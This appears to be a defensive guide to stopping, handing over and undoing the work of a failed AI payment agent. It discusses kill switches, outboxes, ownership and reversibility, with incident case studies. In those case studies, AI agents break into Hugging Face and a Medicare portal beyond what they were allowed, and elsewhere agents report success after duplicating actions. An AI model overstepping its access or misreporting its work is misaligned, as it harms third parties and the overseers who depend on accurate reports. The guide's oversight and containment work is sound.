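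Killing the agent's process may erase the idempotency key of a request in progress, and without that key nobody can safely repeat the request. Many companies also run a supervising program that restarts any process that stops, so a new copy of the agent may begin the batch again with no record of what the old one did. The dashboard may show the run as stopped even though actions are still going out, which discourages people from looking for them.

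Speed matters more than an orderly record when the agent may be working around its controls or an attacker may be directing it. Staff should then cut its network access first, even if they lose some of its state. They can reduce the loss by copying the logs to another machine throughout the run. They also need to send the cancellation requests from a different network connection, or cutting off the agent will also cut them off from the bank.

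### The seven pending payments

The bank will make the seven pending payments unless somebody intervenes. The gateway hold and the paused queue only keep the next 12 payments from reaching the bank. Revoking the agent's bank login does not stop the seven either, because the bank accepted those instructions while the login was still valid.

Suppose the bank lets customers either cancel a submitted payment or suspend it until the end of the day. The company should suspend all seven payments, even though only one goes to the supplier on invoice 24, because nobody yet knows whether the fault is confined to that supplier and a delay of a few hours would do little harm. Ordinary software can send the suspension requests as soon as the check fails, using a login that can suspend payments but not make them.

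If the bank offers only cancellation, the company should immediately cancel the payment to the invoice 24 supplier, before finding out whether the invoice is forged. If the invoice is genuine, the company can pay again the next day. For the other six payments, staff can take a few minutes to compare the receiving accounts with the verified supplier record. They should cancel any payment whose account does not match and any that would settle before they can check it.

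The comparison should use the bank's copy of each instruction, because the agent may have sent the bank something different from the invoice that the account check examined.

A request to suspend a payment can also time out or reach the bank after the payment has settled, so the company has to check the status of all seven with the bank afterwards. In the example, the bank lists seven suspended payments, four settled ones and nothing new from the run. If one of the seven had already settled, the company would have to try to recover the money, which is a separate and less certain process. The suspension ends that evening, so somebody has to decide about each payment by then.

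### Why the stop has to be automatic

Suppose an agent sends 30 messages a minute, or one every two seconds. If a check fails and a person takes four minutes to see the alarm, log in and stop the agent, it sends 120 more messages, compared with one if software holds the messages within two seconds.

An outbox, a queue that holds each outbound action until a check passes, reduces the number further. The company can also set a minimum waiting time so that a later check may catch what an earlier one missed. The following table shows how many messages leave after a check fails, with and without a five-minute wait.

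| Response | No outbox | Outbox with a five-minute wait |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic hold after 2 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| Person at work, after 4 minutes | 120 | 0 |
| Person called at home, after 30 minutes | 900 | 750 |

In general, the number of bad actions that leave is *r* × (*d* + *s* − *w*), where *r* is the number of actions per minute, *d* is the time from the first bad action to the failed check, *s* is the time from the failed check to the stop, and *w* is the waiting time in the outbox. If the result is negative, no bad action leaves. The table assumes that the check fails immediately, so *d* is zero. If the check runs only every ten minutes, up to 300 bad messages can leave before it raises an alarm, and a faster stop cannot prevent this.

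Dehghantanha includes Time-to-Contain as a metric for AI agent security. A company can measure something similar by recording the time from the failed check to the last outbound action. Recording when somebody pressed the stop button is less useful, because actions may continue afterward.

#### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is an automatic stop at a set threshold. In the supplier workflow, one could trip when a batch's total exceeds the approved amount, when the agent submits more than a certain number of payments in an hour, or when a bank account fails to match.

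The right threshold depends on how often the check raises false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 5% of sound invoices, a breaker that trips at the first alarm would stop 87% of batches of 40 sound invoices (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), and staff would soon find a way to turn it off. A breaker that waits for three alarms would still stop 32% of those batches, and it would let two bad invoices through before it acted. With a fixed rule that wrongly flags one invoice in 1,000, a breaker that trips at the first alarm would stop only about 4% of sound batches. It is therefore reasonable to stop the run at the first mismatch in the bank-account check.

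In ordinary software, a circuit breaker often resets itself. After a pause, it lets one request through, and if that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes. A person should reset a breaker that controls payments, because the trial request would be a real payment and the bank may accept it even if the account is wrong.

A breaker also reacts only to what it counts. An agent that pays one wrong account a day will never exceed an hourly limit.

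#### Outboxes

An outbox is set up before a failure occurs. The agent writes each ledger entry and the matching payment instruction to the company's database in a single step, so that neither is recorded without the other. A separate program then reads the instructions, runs the check and sends those that pass. To stop the payments, staff only have to pause this program. The unsent instructions remain in the database, where staff can inspect and delete them without involving the bank.

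If the supplier workflow had used an outbox that released payments only after the whole batch passed its checks, all 11 payments would still have been in the database when invoice 24 failed. A second outbox could have held each notice until the bank confirmed that the payment had settled, so seven suppliers would not have received notices of payments that may never arrive.

An outbox delays payments. In a batch of 40 invoices, one doubtful invoice would hold up the other 39 unless staff could remove it. A company could instead release payments supplier by supplier, but that would have stopped both earlier payments to the invoice 24 supplier only if that supplier's invoices had waited for one another. An outbox can also send an action twice if the sending program crashes after dispatch but before recording the result, so each instruction still needs an idempotency key. Nor does an outbox stop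 a payment that wrongly passes the check.

### The NCSC's advice of August 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI* on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says formal guidance will eventually replace this advice.

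According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, an organisation should always be able to halt an agent's activity immediately once someone detects or reports an incident. The NCSC adds that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agent and the model behind it.

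Cutting that link works because the agent program usually depends on a model that runs elsewhere, and it cannot choose a next step without that model. But scripts the program has already started can keep running, which is why the NCSC also mentions network access.

Several other recommendations make a stop easier to carry out. Turner reports that the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity and credentials with the shortest practical lifetime, and suggests proxies that insert credentials into requests without exposing them to the agent. The NCSC also recommends logs that nobody can alter, where possible. It suggests running agents only during office hours at first and extending the hours once the controls have proved effective. This is the easiest protection for a company that relies on a person to stop its agents.

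The advice has limits as a basis for a containment plan for payments, because it is mainly for organisations that give agents a high degree of autonomy and covers security more than ordinary errors. The published accounts don't define "immediately" in seconds or include test results. A company has to set its own time limit, based on how fast its agent acts and how soon its payments settle.

In an August NCSC statement about incidents during AI testing, chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse said that detection after the fact would not be enough. He called for real-time oversight and clear plans for the unexpected.

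### Detection and containment in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The timeline of the incident shows how long containment can take when an organisation does not know that its own agents are responsible.

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the first warning signs appeared well before the attack. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware), which relies on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, covers the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes the days that followed.

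| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The attack on Hugging Face takes place over a weekend |
| Two days after detection | Hugging Face ends the attack |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by autonomous agents without knowing whose they are; OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about it |
| 19 | OpenAI identifies an attack on one of its own internal systems and starts revoking credentials |
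| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learns that Hugging Face has already done so, and realises that the two incidents are the same |
| 21 | OpenAI publishes a statement |

Hugging Face contained the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents had caused it. OpenAI started revoking credentials eight days after the attack began. It could have stopped the agents at any time if it had known which ones to stop and why.

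A company with a payment agent could be in the same position on a smaller scale. The first sign of a wrong payment may be a call from a supplier or the bank, and whoever answers needs a quick way to find the run that made the payment. The NCSC advises organisations to make it easy for outsiders to identify an agent's activity as theirs. In the supplier case, the company could do this at almost no cost by putting a run number in the payment reference and an emergency telephone number in each notice.

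OpenAI's response also supports the last step of the stop sequence. OpenAI (2026) said it brought in outside advisers early in the response, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of what the models had done. In its later technical report, OpenAI listed a more centralised incident-response process among its planned changes. It also claimed that safeguards it already uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, OpenAI had a suitable detector but was not using it where these agents ran.

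### The dispute over kill switches

A kill switch shuts down an agent, or all agents, at once. The argument for one is that an agent acts faster than people can discuss what to do. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx compares an agent to a user who works nights and weekends, and says that someone must be able to stop it "without a meeting". Checkmarx sells software-security products, but the arithmetic of the 120 messages supports the same conclusion.

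Critics warn that stopping an agent can interrupt the services that depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about government-ordered shutdowns, which could interrupt businesses that use a model. A company faces the same problem internally if its only way to stop an agent also shuts down customer support. Staff will hesitate to use it over one suspicious invoice, and the payments will continue in the meantime. This is a good argument for adding narrower stops, which people are more likely to use early.

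Staff also need to know which agent to switch off. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, argues that a separate identity for each agent solves this, since staff who see something odd can tell which agent did it and switch off only that one. That works if the agent acted directly, but if it passed the job to a second agent, the logs will show the second agent's identity, and switching that one off leaves the source of the problem running. Each request should therefore carry the identity of the run that started it. If nobody can trace the request, the company has to stop all the agents that exchange jobs with each other.

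The strongest objection to a kill switch in a payment workflow is that it cannot recall an instruction the agent has already sent. The seven pending payments would settle even if the company shut down every agent. A kill switch is still worth having as the widest of several stops, but stopping those payments would require another control.

Whatever the scope, the plan must say who may order the stop, and it should let software order the narrow ones.

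### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. For agents, the safe state is the most important part of this requirement, because a workflow is not safe if its agent halts with 12 payments still in a queue.

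These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Paying company suppliers is not on the list, so the workflow in the example probably falls outside Article 14. The article is still a useful standard for judging a stop procedure.

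The United States has no comparable federal law, but a bill has been introduced in the House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's statement on Hugging Face. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order emergency action against a system that might cause catastrophic harm.

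In August, Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) still listed the bill as under deliberation. The bill would apply to systems above a certain level of computing power, so its duties would fall on companies such as OpenAI rather than on a business that uses their models to pay invoices.

Supporters quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argue that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems. One also predicts, without offering evidence, that developers with reliable controls will release products faster and win more customers.

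If the bill became law, an emergency order could still affect the supplier workflow by switching off the model it uses. As with killing the process first, the agent would stop in the middle of a batch while its queues, credentials and pending payments remained active. An ordinary outage at the model's provider has the same effect. The gateway should therefore hold all outbound actions whenever the agent loses contact with its model, even if no check has failed.

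## Naming the next owner and handing over partial work

Somebody has to release or cancel each of the seven suspended payments before the evening. That person was not watching the run and will probably be busy with something else when the alarm comes. The plan has to specify in advance who takes the case, how quickly, and what information they will receive.

### Who may do what

People use "owner" for several jobs that need not belong to the same person.

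| Role | What the person decides | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Whether the workflow should exist, and with which checks | Finance director |
| Next owner | What happens to this failed run | Accounts payable manager on duty |
| Authority to stop | Whether to halt a run, a tool or an agent | The automatic hold, and anyone in accounts or IT operations |
| Authority to undo | Whether to cancel a payment, ask for money back or reverse an entry | Treasury manager for payments, accounts payable manager for the ledger |
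| Authority to notify | What suppliers, the bank and others hear, and when | Accounts payable manager for suppliers, treasury manager for the bank |
| Authority to restart | Whether the agent may run again | Finance director |

Many people should be able to stop the workflow, but fewer should be able to undo its actions. A mistaken stop usually causes only a delay, while a mistaken cancellation leaves a genuine bill unpaid and a mistaken ledger reversal corrupts the accounts.

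The finance director is a poor choice as next owner. She may be in a meeting when the check fails, and she may not know how to read the bank's payment list. The manager on duty can act at once but shouldn't have to answer for how somebody else designed the workflow.

In a small company, one person may hold most of these powers, but whoever clears a bank-account mismatch should not also be able to change the supplier record. Otherwise, someone sending a forged invoice would need to deceive only one person.

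The NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (15 May 2026, reprinted by New Business) lists five things an organisation should settle before it connects an agent to real systems or data: who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The post adds that these people should have the power and the incentive to intervene. The incentive is easy to overlook, but an accounts manager judged only by how many invoices go out on time has a reason to approve a doubtful one. The list doesn't cover who undoes the agent's actions, who notifies people or who restarts the agent, so a company that answers only these five questions could stop its agent and then find that nobody present has the authority to cancel a payment.

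Article 26 of the EU AI Act places a related duty on deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The duty applies from the same postponed dates as Article 14, in December 2027 and August 2028, and probably doesn't cover supplier payments either. The four conditions are still a good test of a proposed owner. For example, a duty manager without a bank login would fail the test because they have competence but no authority.

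### An owner for every check

The next owner should depend on what decision the failure requires. If a bank account doesn't match, someone has to determine whether the new account belongs to the supplier, which takes access to the supplier record and a telephone call. If the batch total exceeds the approved amount, whoever approved the batch should decide what to do. Listing a generic owner such as "finance operations" for both checks would send at least one of these failures to the wrong people.

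Suppose the check on invoice 24 fails at 14:10 and the bank's suspension ends at 18:00. The plan's row for this check could read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Check | Supplier bank account match, version 3 |
| Next owner | Accounts payable manager on duty, by telephone alarm |
| Backup | Treasury manager on duty |
| Time limit for accepting the case | 15 minutes for the manager, then 15 minutes for the backup |
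| After 16:00 | The alarm goes to both at once, and the first to accept owns the case |
| Default if nobody accepts | The run stays on hold; at 17:30, software cancels every suspended payment that nobody has released |
| First task | Call the supplier on the number in the verified record, never the number on the invoice |

The time limits are calculated backwards from the deadline. If cancellations have to reach the bank by 17:30, and checking seven accounts and telephoning the supplier takes an hour, somebody must accept the case by 16:30. A failure at 14:10 leaves 140 minutes to find that person, more than enough to give two people 15 minutes each to respond. A failure at 16:20 leaves only ten minutes, which is why the row changes after 16:00.

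A default action has to work without anyone's judgement and should be easy to reverse. Cancelling the seven payments makes them a day late at worst. If they went through at 18:00 instead, a missed alarm would have the same effect as an approval. The software login that suspends payments therefore also needs permission to cancel them, but still not to make them.

A person accepts a case by telling the system "I have this", and the system records their name and the time. A delivered message or an opened email is weaker evidence, because the reader may assume that a colleague is already dealing with the case. The decision should have a second time limit, in case someone accepts the case and then gets called away.

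Setting a time limit in writing does not ensure that people meet it. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports on an audit of Services Australia, which runs Australia's Medicare health programme. Between July 2019 and June 2025, the agency processed only 27% of confirmed privacy breaches within the required time. These cases did not involve AI, and the legal limit for assessing a possible breach was 30 days, far longer than a payment workflow can allow. A 15-minute limit needs an alarm that automatically alerts the next person if the first does not respond.

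### Owners that do not work

The agent is the worst candidate for next owner, because its work has just failed the check. It may repeat the same misreading, and Li's agents usually reported success even when they had duplicated an action. According to the NCSC post reprinted in New Business, people remain accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences. The agent can still pass information to the next owner. According to DIGIT, the NCSC advised in August that an agent's instructions should make clear when it must stop and ask for human approval.

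Naming a whole team, such as "the accounts team", as the next owner can leave the work undone or cause it to be done twice. Nobody acts if each person who sees the alarm assumes someone else is handling it. If two people act separately, one might release a suspended payment while the other cancels it and pays the supplier by hand, so the supplier is paid twice.

A shared inbox adds delay to the same problem. People read messages when their working routine allows, and the sender can't tell whether anyone has read them. An inbox can be a good place to keep a copy of the failure record, but in one case this year it failed as the only route to an owner.

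### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model found a way into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI was running the model internally, without the full safeguards of its public products, and had given it a research question about spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The table's entry for the 1 September meeting comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

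| Date (eastern Australia) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The model gains access to the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive meets the deputy prime minister; the incident does not come up | 74 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
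| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia finds the email in a daily sweep of that inbox | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 pm | Services Australia takes the portal offline, having confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

Some accounts, including EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), give the date of the access as 18 June, which was still the date in San Francisco.

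For most of the 83 days before the email, OpenAI had not yet recorded the incident, so no notification rule could have shortened that period. The review that found the incident began only after the Hugging Face attack in July, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

The next 29 days are different because OpenAI knew by then. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* gives OpenAI's reason for the gap as "validating and investigating the facts". That is a real task, but the explanation doesn't show whether anyone was assigned to give notice or had a deadline for doing so. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

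The email sat unread in the inbox for another 35 and a half hours. This was the shortest of the delays and the easiest to avoid, since a phone call to a staffed security desk would have prevented it. After reading the email, Services Australia took four more days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw and close the portal. Taking a statistics website offline is a mild step that the agency could reverse in minutes. The equivalent step in the supplier case is the automatic hold, which takes effect before anyone has validated anything.

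Australia may eventually set a legal time limit for reporting this kind of event. EconoTimes reports that the government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the incident, including one to consider making such reporting mandatory and time-bound. The recommendation has no start date and creates no duty yet.

### Workflows that cross companies

In the Medicare case, only OpenAI had the record of what its model had done, and only Services Australia could close the portal. The same split arises when a company rents its payment agent from a software vendor. The vendor's staff see a failed check and assume that the customer will handle its own payments. The customer's staff see an error in the vendor's product and open a support ticket. Both reactions are reasonable, but they leave nobody dealing with the payments when the suspension expires at 18:00.

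The next owner should be whoever can change the effect outside the workflow, regardless of who caused the failure. In the supplier case that is the paying company, because the bank takes instructions only from its customer. The vendor must then provide evidence within a set time, and the two can settle who was at fault later.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, consider the harder case where agents from two companies work on one job. In their example, a personal assistant agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, then passes the paperwork to a letting agency's agent. They propose that the permission token passed between the agents should also carry the remedy, such as an instruction to cancel a pending charge. Otherwise the second agent, which never saw the original plan, would not know what to do if the job failed. They concede that it is legally unsettled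 who must carry out the remedy when the agency's agent causes the failure but the user's agent issued the permission, and that the token cannot express liability.

So the answer has to be in the contract, and contracts often lack it. In May, the US standards institute NIST brought more than 400 people together for a workshop on AI incidents, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that stronger terms on incident notification and vendor responsibilities were among the needs they identified. For a rented payment agent, the contract should settle at least:

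- the staffed role on each side that takes the call, with a telephone number that works when the agent does
- how soon after a failed check the vendor must tell the customer, even if it doesn't know the cause
- which logs the vendor hands over, how fast, and how long it keeps them
- whether the customer can stop the agent without asking the vendor
- who speaks to suppliers and the bank.

The customer also has to be able to trace a strange payment to an agent and then to a person. SC Media suggests picking any login an agent is using and checking whether the system can, within two minutes, produce the whole chain back to the human who authorised the work. The two-minute limit is a rule of thumb, but a trace that takes an afternoon delays finding the owner by that long. Companies without a full register of agents can start with a manual list of the agents that touch important work, including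 their tools and owners.

### Staffing the reviews

A named owner is only useful if that person has time to do the work. The check in the earlier example raised 67 alarms in 1,000 runs, 49 of them false. At 1,000 runs a day and 12 minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take 13.4 hours a day.

Two reviewers can cover 13.4 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but they are too few if cases have a 15-minute limit, because alarms arrive unevenly and some reviews take much longer than others. The table uses the standard queueing formula for random arrivals and variable review times, and assumes that the reviewers do nothing else for eight hours.

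| Reviewers | Share of their time in use | Average wait before a review starts | Cases that wait more than 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than all of it | Grows all day; 27 cases left over each evening | Nearly all |
| 2 | 84% | 28 minutes | 51% |
| 3 | 56% | 3 minutes | 6% |
| 4 | 42% | Under 1 minute | Under 1% |

The limit holds because of the third reviewer, who looks idle for almost half the day. A manager who sees only the utilisation figure will be tempted to cut the post. Alternatively, the company can limit the agent's runs to what its reviewers can handle. Two reviewers kept busy no more than 70% of the time can handle 56 alarms a day, or about 840 runs at this alarm rate.

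#### What overload does to a review

A single reviewer clearing all 67 alarms in a day would have about seven minutes for each. The reviewer would first skip the slow steps, such as calling the supplier, which are the ones that catch a forgery. The reviewer would also learn that most alarms are false. Someone who released every item without looking would be right 73% of the time, so a company has to judge its reviewers by how many faulty runs they let through rather than by their overall accuracy. It can measure this, for instance, by adding a few known errors to the queue.

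Ancker and colleagues (2017) measured something similar in medicine. Their paper, *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, covers how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to prompts from their record software. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit, and by 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders. The amount of work, measured by visits and patients, made no clear difference.

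Ignoring a reminder isn't always a mistake, and a held payment is harder to ignore than a pop-up. Still, the pattern suggests that clustered and repeated alarms do more harm than a high daily total. An outdated supplier record can trigger the same alarm on every invoice from that supplier, so the software should group those alarms into one case that needs one decision.

Bhatia and Neuman argue that if a company sets its checks to be very cautious, people will be asked to confirm things all day and will start to approve without reading. This reduces the machine's errors but increases human ones. Their paper reports no experiments and bases this point on earlier research into security warnings.

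### What the handover record contains

A handover record describes the whole interrupted job, whereas the failure record from the previous stage describes one failed check. Its reader has to be able to act on it within minutes. Bhatia and Neuman complain that current systems produce detailed logs for investigators reviewing events months later, but nothing for the person who must decide now. They ask for a short summary of what the system completed, what it undid, what is pending and what can't be reversed.

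For a payment batch, a few more entries are worth the space.

| Part of the record | Entry at 14:25 |
|---|---|
| Decide first | Release or cancel the 7 suspended payments before 17:30 |
| Goal | Pay 40 approved supplier invoices, post each in the ledger and notify each supplier |
| Done | 23 ledger entries posted; 4 payments settled; 11 payment notices sent |
| Pending | 7 payments suspended at the bank; 12 payments in the paused queue; invoice 24 on hold; invoices 25 to 40 not started |
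| Unknown | Why the account on invoice 24 differs; which account received the settled payment to the same supplier; which account the suspended one would reach |
| Must not be repeated | The 23 ledger entries, the 4 settled payments and the 11 notices; the 7 suspended payments, unless the bank confirms cancellation |
| Evidence | Failure record; invoice files; bank's payment list at 14:20; idempotency key of each payment request |
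| Locks held | Hold on the run; paused payment queue; this supplier's record closed to changes; all 40 invoices blocked from manual payment |
| Deadlines | 17:30, automatic cancellation; 18:00, suspension ends; Friday, first unpaid invoice falls due |
| Who has been told | Accounts payable manager, accepted 14:18; treasury manager, 14:20; no supplier; not the bank's fraud desk |

The locks keep colleagues from interfering while trying to help. A clerk who notices the mismatch might update the supplier record to match the invoice, which would make the check pass. Another might see an unpaid bill and pay it by hand while the agent's payment is only suspended. But a forgotten lock will leave invoices unpaid for weeks, so the next owner takes over the locks along with the case and has to lift each one before closing the case.

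"Unknown" needs its own line in a handover record because people tend to drop doubts when they pass information on. The Medicare documents contain an example. OpenAI's first email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but disclosed that the model had read parts of internal files. Information Age quotes a ministerial briefing from eight days later as saying there was no evidence of access to "credentials or data". According to IT-Online, OpenAI's later public account listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The first email had honestly reported the findings of an unfinished review, but the briefing left out the parts that should have worried its readers. A handover record should have separate entries for "not yet checked", "checked and found nothing" and "confirmed absent".

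As with the failure record, software should take the amounts, times and states from the bank and the ledger, though an agent may draft the summary. SC Media recommends keeping six kinds of evidence:

- the agent's prompt and context
- the tools it could use
- a log of its actions
- the chain of authority behind it
- its outputs and where they went
- its configuration.

The action log should show the information the agent had at each step, the action it chose and the result. The article warns against requiring a record of the model's inner reasoning, since most systems do not expose it and any summary they provide may not match the actual computation. These details should sit behind links, because a manager with three hours to settle seven payments doesn't need the prompt on the first page.

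### Evidence from hospital handovers

The best measurements of structured handovers come from hospitals, where doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. The I-PASS method gives each handover five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a handoff program with trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals, comparing 10,740 admissions before and after its introduction. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Non-preventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had healthier patients in the second period. Handovers took about two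 and a half minutes per patient both before and after the change.

The study had no comparison group during the same months, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals also introduced training, observation and feedback together with the form, so nobody can tell how much the form contributed. In a 2023 follow-up across 32 hospitals, Starmer and colleagues found 47% fewer harmful events linked to handovers, but they relied on the doctors' own reports.

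A business case for an agent workflow should not include I-PASS's 23% reduction in medical errors. Unlike a doctor going off shift, an agent whose process has ended can't answer questions, and if somebody restarts it and asks, it may invent a plausible answer. The written record therefore has to include more than an I-PASS sheet does. On the other hand, software can copy a payment's status from the bank without making mistakes from fatigue, so some of the errors that I-PASS prevents should be rarer to begin with.

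The receiver's synthesis is the part most worth copying, because it takes a minute and tests whether the receiver understood the record. The accounts payable manager would state, to a colleague or in a text box, that seven payments need a decision by 17:30, that nobody may resend the four settled ones, and that the supplier gets a call on the number in the record. A company can also test the form before any failure by giving a sample record to a clerk who knows nothing about the run and asking which invoices are safe to pay now. If the clerk answers wrongly, the form is usually missing a line.

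### Resuming or starting again

After the manager has settled the urgent payments, the rest of the batch still needs processing. If nothing has left the workflow, the obvious choice is to start again from invoice 1. An agent that has only drafted 23 ledger entries can discard them and draft them again, and a fresh run doesn't carry over whatever went wrong in the old one.

In the supplier case, a fresh run would post 23 ledger entries twice. It might also pay four suppliers twice unless it reuses the original idempotency keys. Bhatia and Neuman cite earlier work on a system called ACRFence, which showed that repeating a step is unsafe because an agent restored to an earlier state may produce a subtly different request.

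Resuming the old run at invoice 25, by contrast, keeps the agent's context, including any misreading that caused the failure. If the queue has been cleared in the meantime, resuming also skips the 12 invoices that have a ledger entry but no payment, and the ledger would not show that any payments were missing.

A safer course is to start a new agent with an empty context and give it a list of work built from the bank's records and the ledger. Each group of invoices needs different treatment.

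| Invoices | What remains to be done |
|---|---|
| 4 with settled payments | Nothing, unless the inquiry finds a wrong account |
| 7 with suspended payments | A person releases or cancels each one; a cancelled payment needs a new decision |
| 12 with a ledger entry and no payment | Check the account, pay and notify; no new ledger entry |
| Invoice 24 | Wait for the manager's decision |
| 16 not started | The full process |

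Staff could also work through this list by hand. Either way, the list has to exist before anyone approves a restart.

### The person left waiting

A workflow can stop as designed and still leave someone worse off. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, the letting agency's agent demands the tenant's full bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor correctly ends the job. The tenant has already paid the holding deposit, which she forfeits because the application is incomplete, and she sees only a generic error message. Had she dealt with the agency herself, she could have argued, asked for a manager or decided that the flat was worth the intrusion. Bhatia and Neuman argue that if aborting a job would cause an irreversible loss, the system should first show the user the choice and let her make it.

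One acknowledged weakness of the proposal is that the user may be asleep or offline. Another is that a fraudster could exploit the same rule by making refusal always look expensive. Payments should therefore be held before the user is asked to choose, while the loss is still avoidable. The tenant could get an hour to decide whether to send the documents, and nothing would be sent in the meantime.

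In the supplier case, the people waiting are mostly outside the company. Seven suppliers have a notice for money that has not arrived, and another 28 invoices, not counting invoice 24, have had no payment. None of these suppliers will see the dashboard that shows the incident as contained. The accounts payable manager should keep the case open until, for each of the 40 invoices, the company has paid or rejected it or a named colleague has agreed to settle it by a set date.

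## Undoing actions already taken

The accounts payable manager can still stop the seven suspended payments. But four others have settled, 23 entries are in the ledger, and suppliers have received 11 notices. No single method undoes all of these, and the manager has about three hours, too little time to work out a method for each. The company should therefore have sorted the agent's tools by how to undo their effects before the agent first used them.

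### Three classes of action

Each class has a rule about what must exist before launch.

| Class | What undoing it means | What must exist before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | Staff can put the system back exactly as it was | A snapshot (a saved copy of the system's state) and someone who can restore it |
| Compensable | A new action offsets the effect, at some cost | A written compensating action and a person with the authority to take it |
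| Irreversible | Nothing reliably reverses the effect | Approval before the action |

The supplier workflow has tools in all three classes.

| Tool | Class | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | No effect to undo | None |
| Save a draft in the agent's workspace | Restorable | Copy the workspace before each run |
| Post a ledger entry | Compensable | Post the opposite entry, on the accounts payable manager's authority |
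| Submit a payment | Compensable until it settles, then irreversible | Cancel it while it is pending, on the treasury manager's authority; require approval beforehand if it could settle before the last check |
| Send a payment notice | Irreversible | Approve it only once the bank confirms the payment |

Restoring a ledger database from this morning's copy would erase the entries other staff have posted since then, along with the agent's. Accountants instead correct an entry by posting its opposite, which leaves both on the record.

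*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that grades each tool call before it happens, using rules that a person has written for each tool. It has a separate grade for actions that someone can reverse only while a certain condition holds, such as a payment that has not yet settled. The software looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the call and scores each step from 0 to 1. A compensating step scores *w* × (1 − *l*), where *w* is the rule author's confidence in the rule and *l* is the share lost in the process. An irreversible action scores zero. The sequence gets the lowest score among its steps, and the software blocks any call that scores below 0.80. For example, if a company gave bank recalls a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.3, they would score 0.63, and the software would block any payment that only a recall could undo.

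However, blocking actions can make agents worse at their tasks. Kang and colleagues tested six models in three simulated customer-service settings, and blocking raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations. A small model handling airline bookings improved from 0.35 to 0.46, while a stronger one serving retail customers fell from 0.38 to 0.17. These scores don't measure how much harm the blocks prevented, but they suggest that a company should send irreversible actions to a person for approval instead of forbidding them.

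The company should also ask whether software can hold an effect back. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) treats this as separate from whether the effect is reversible. For instance, an outbox can easily delay an email, even though nobody can unsend it once it goes out.

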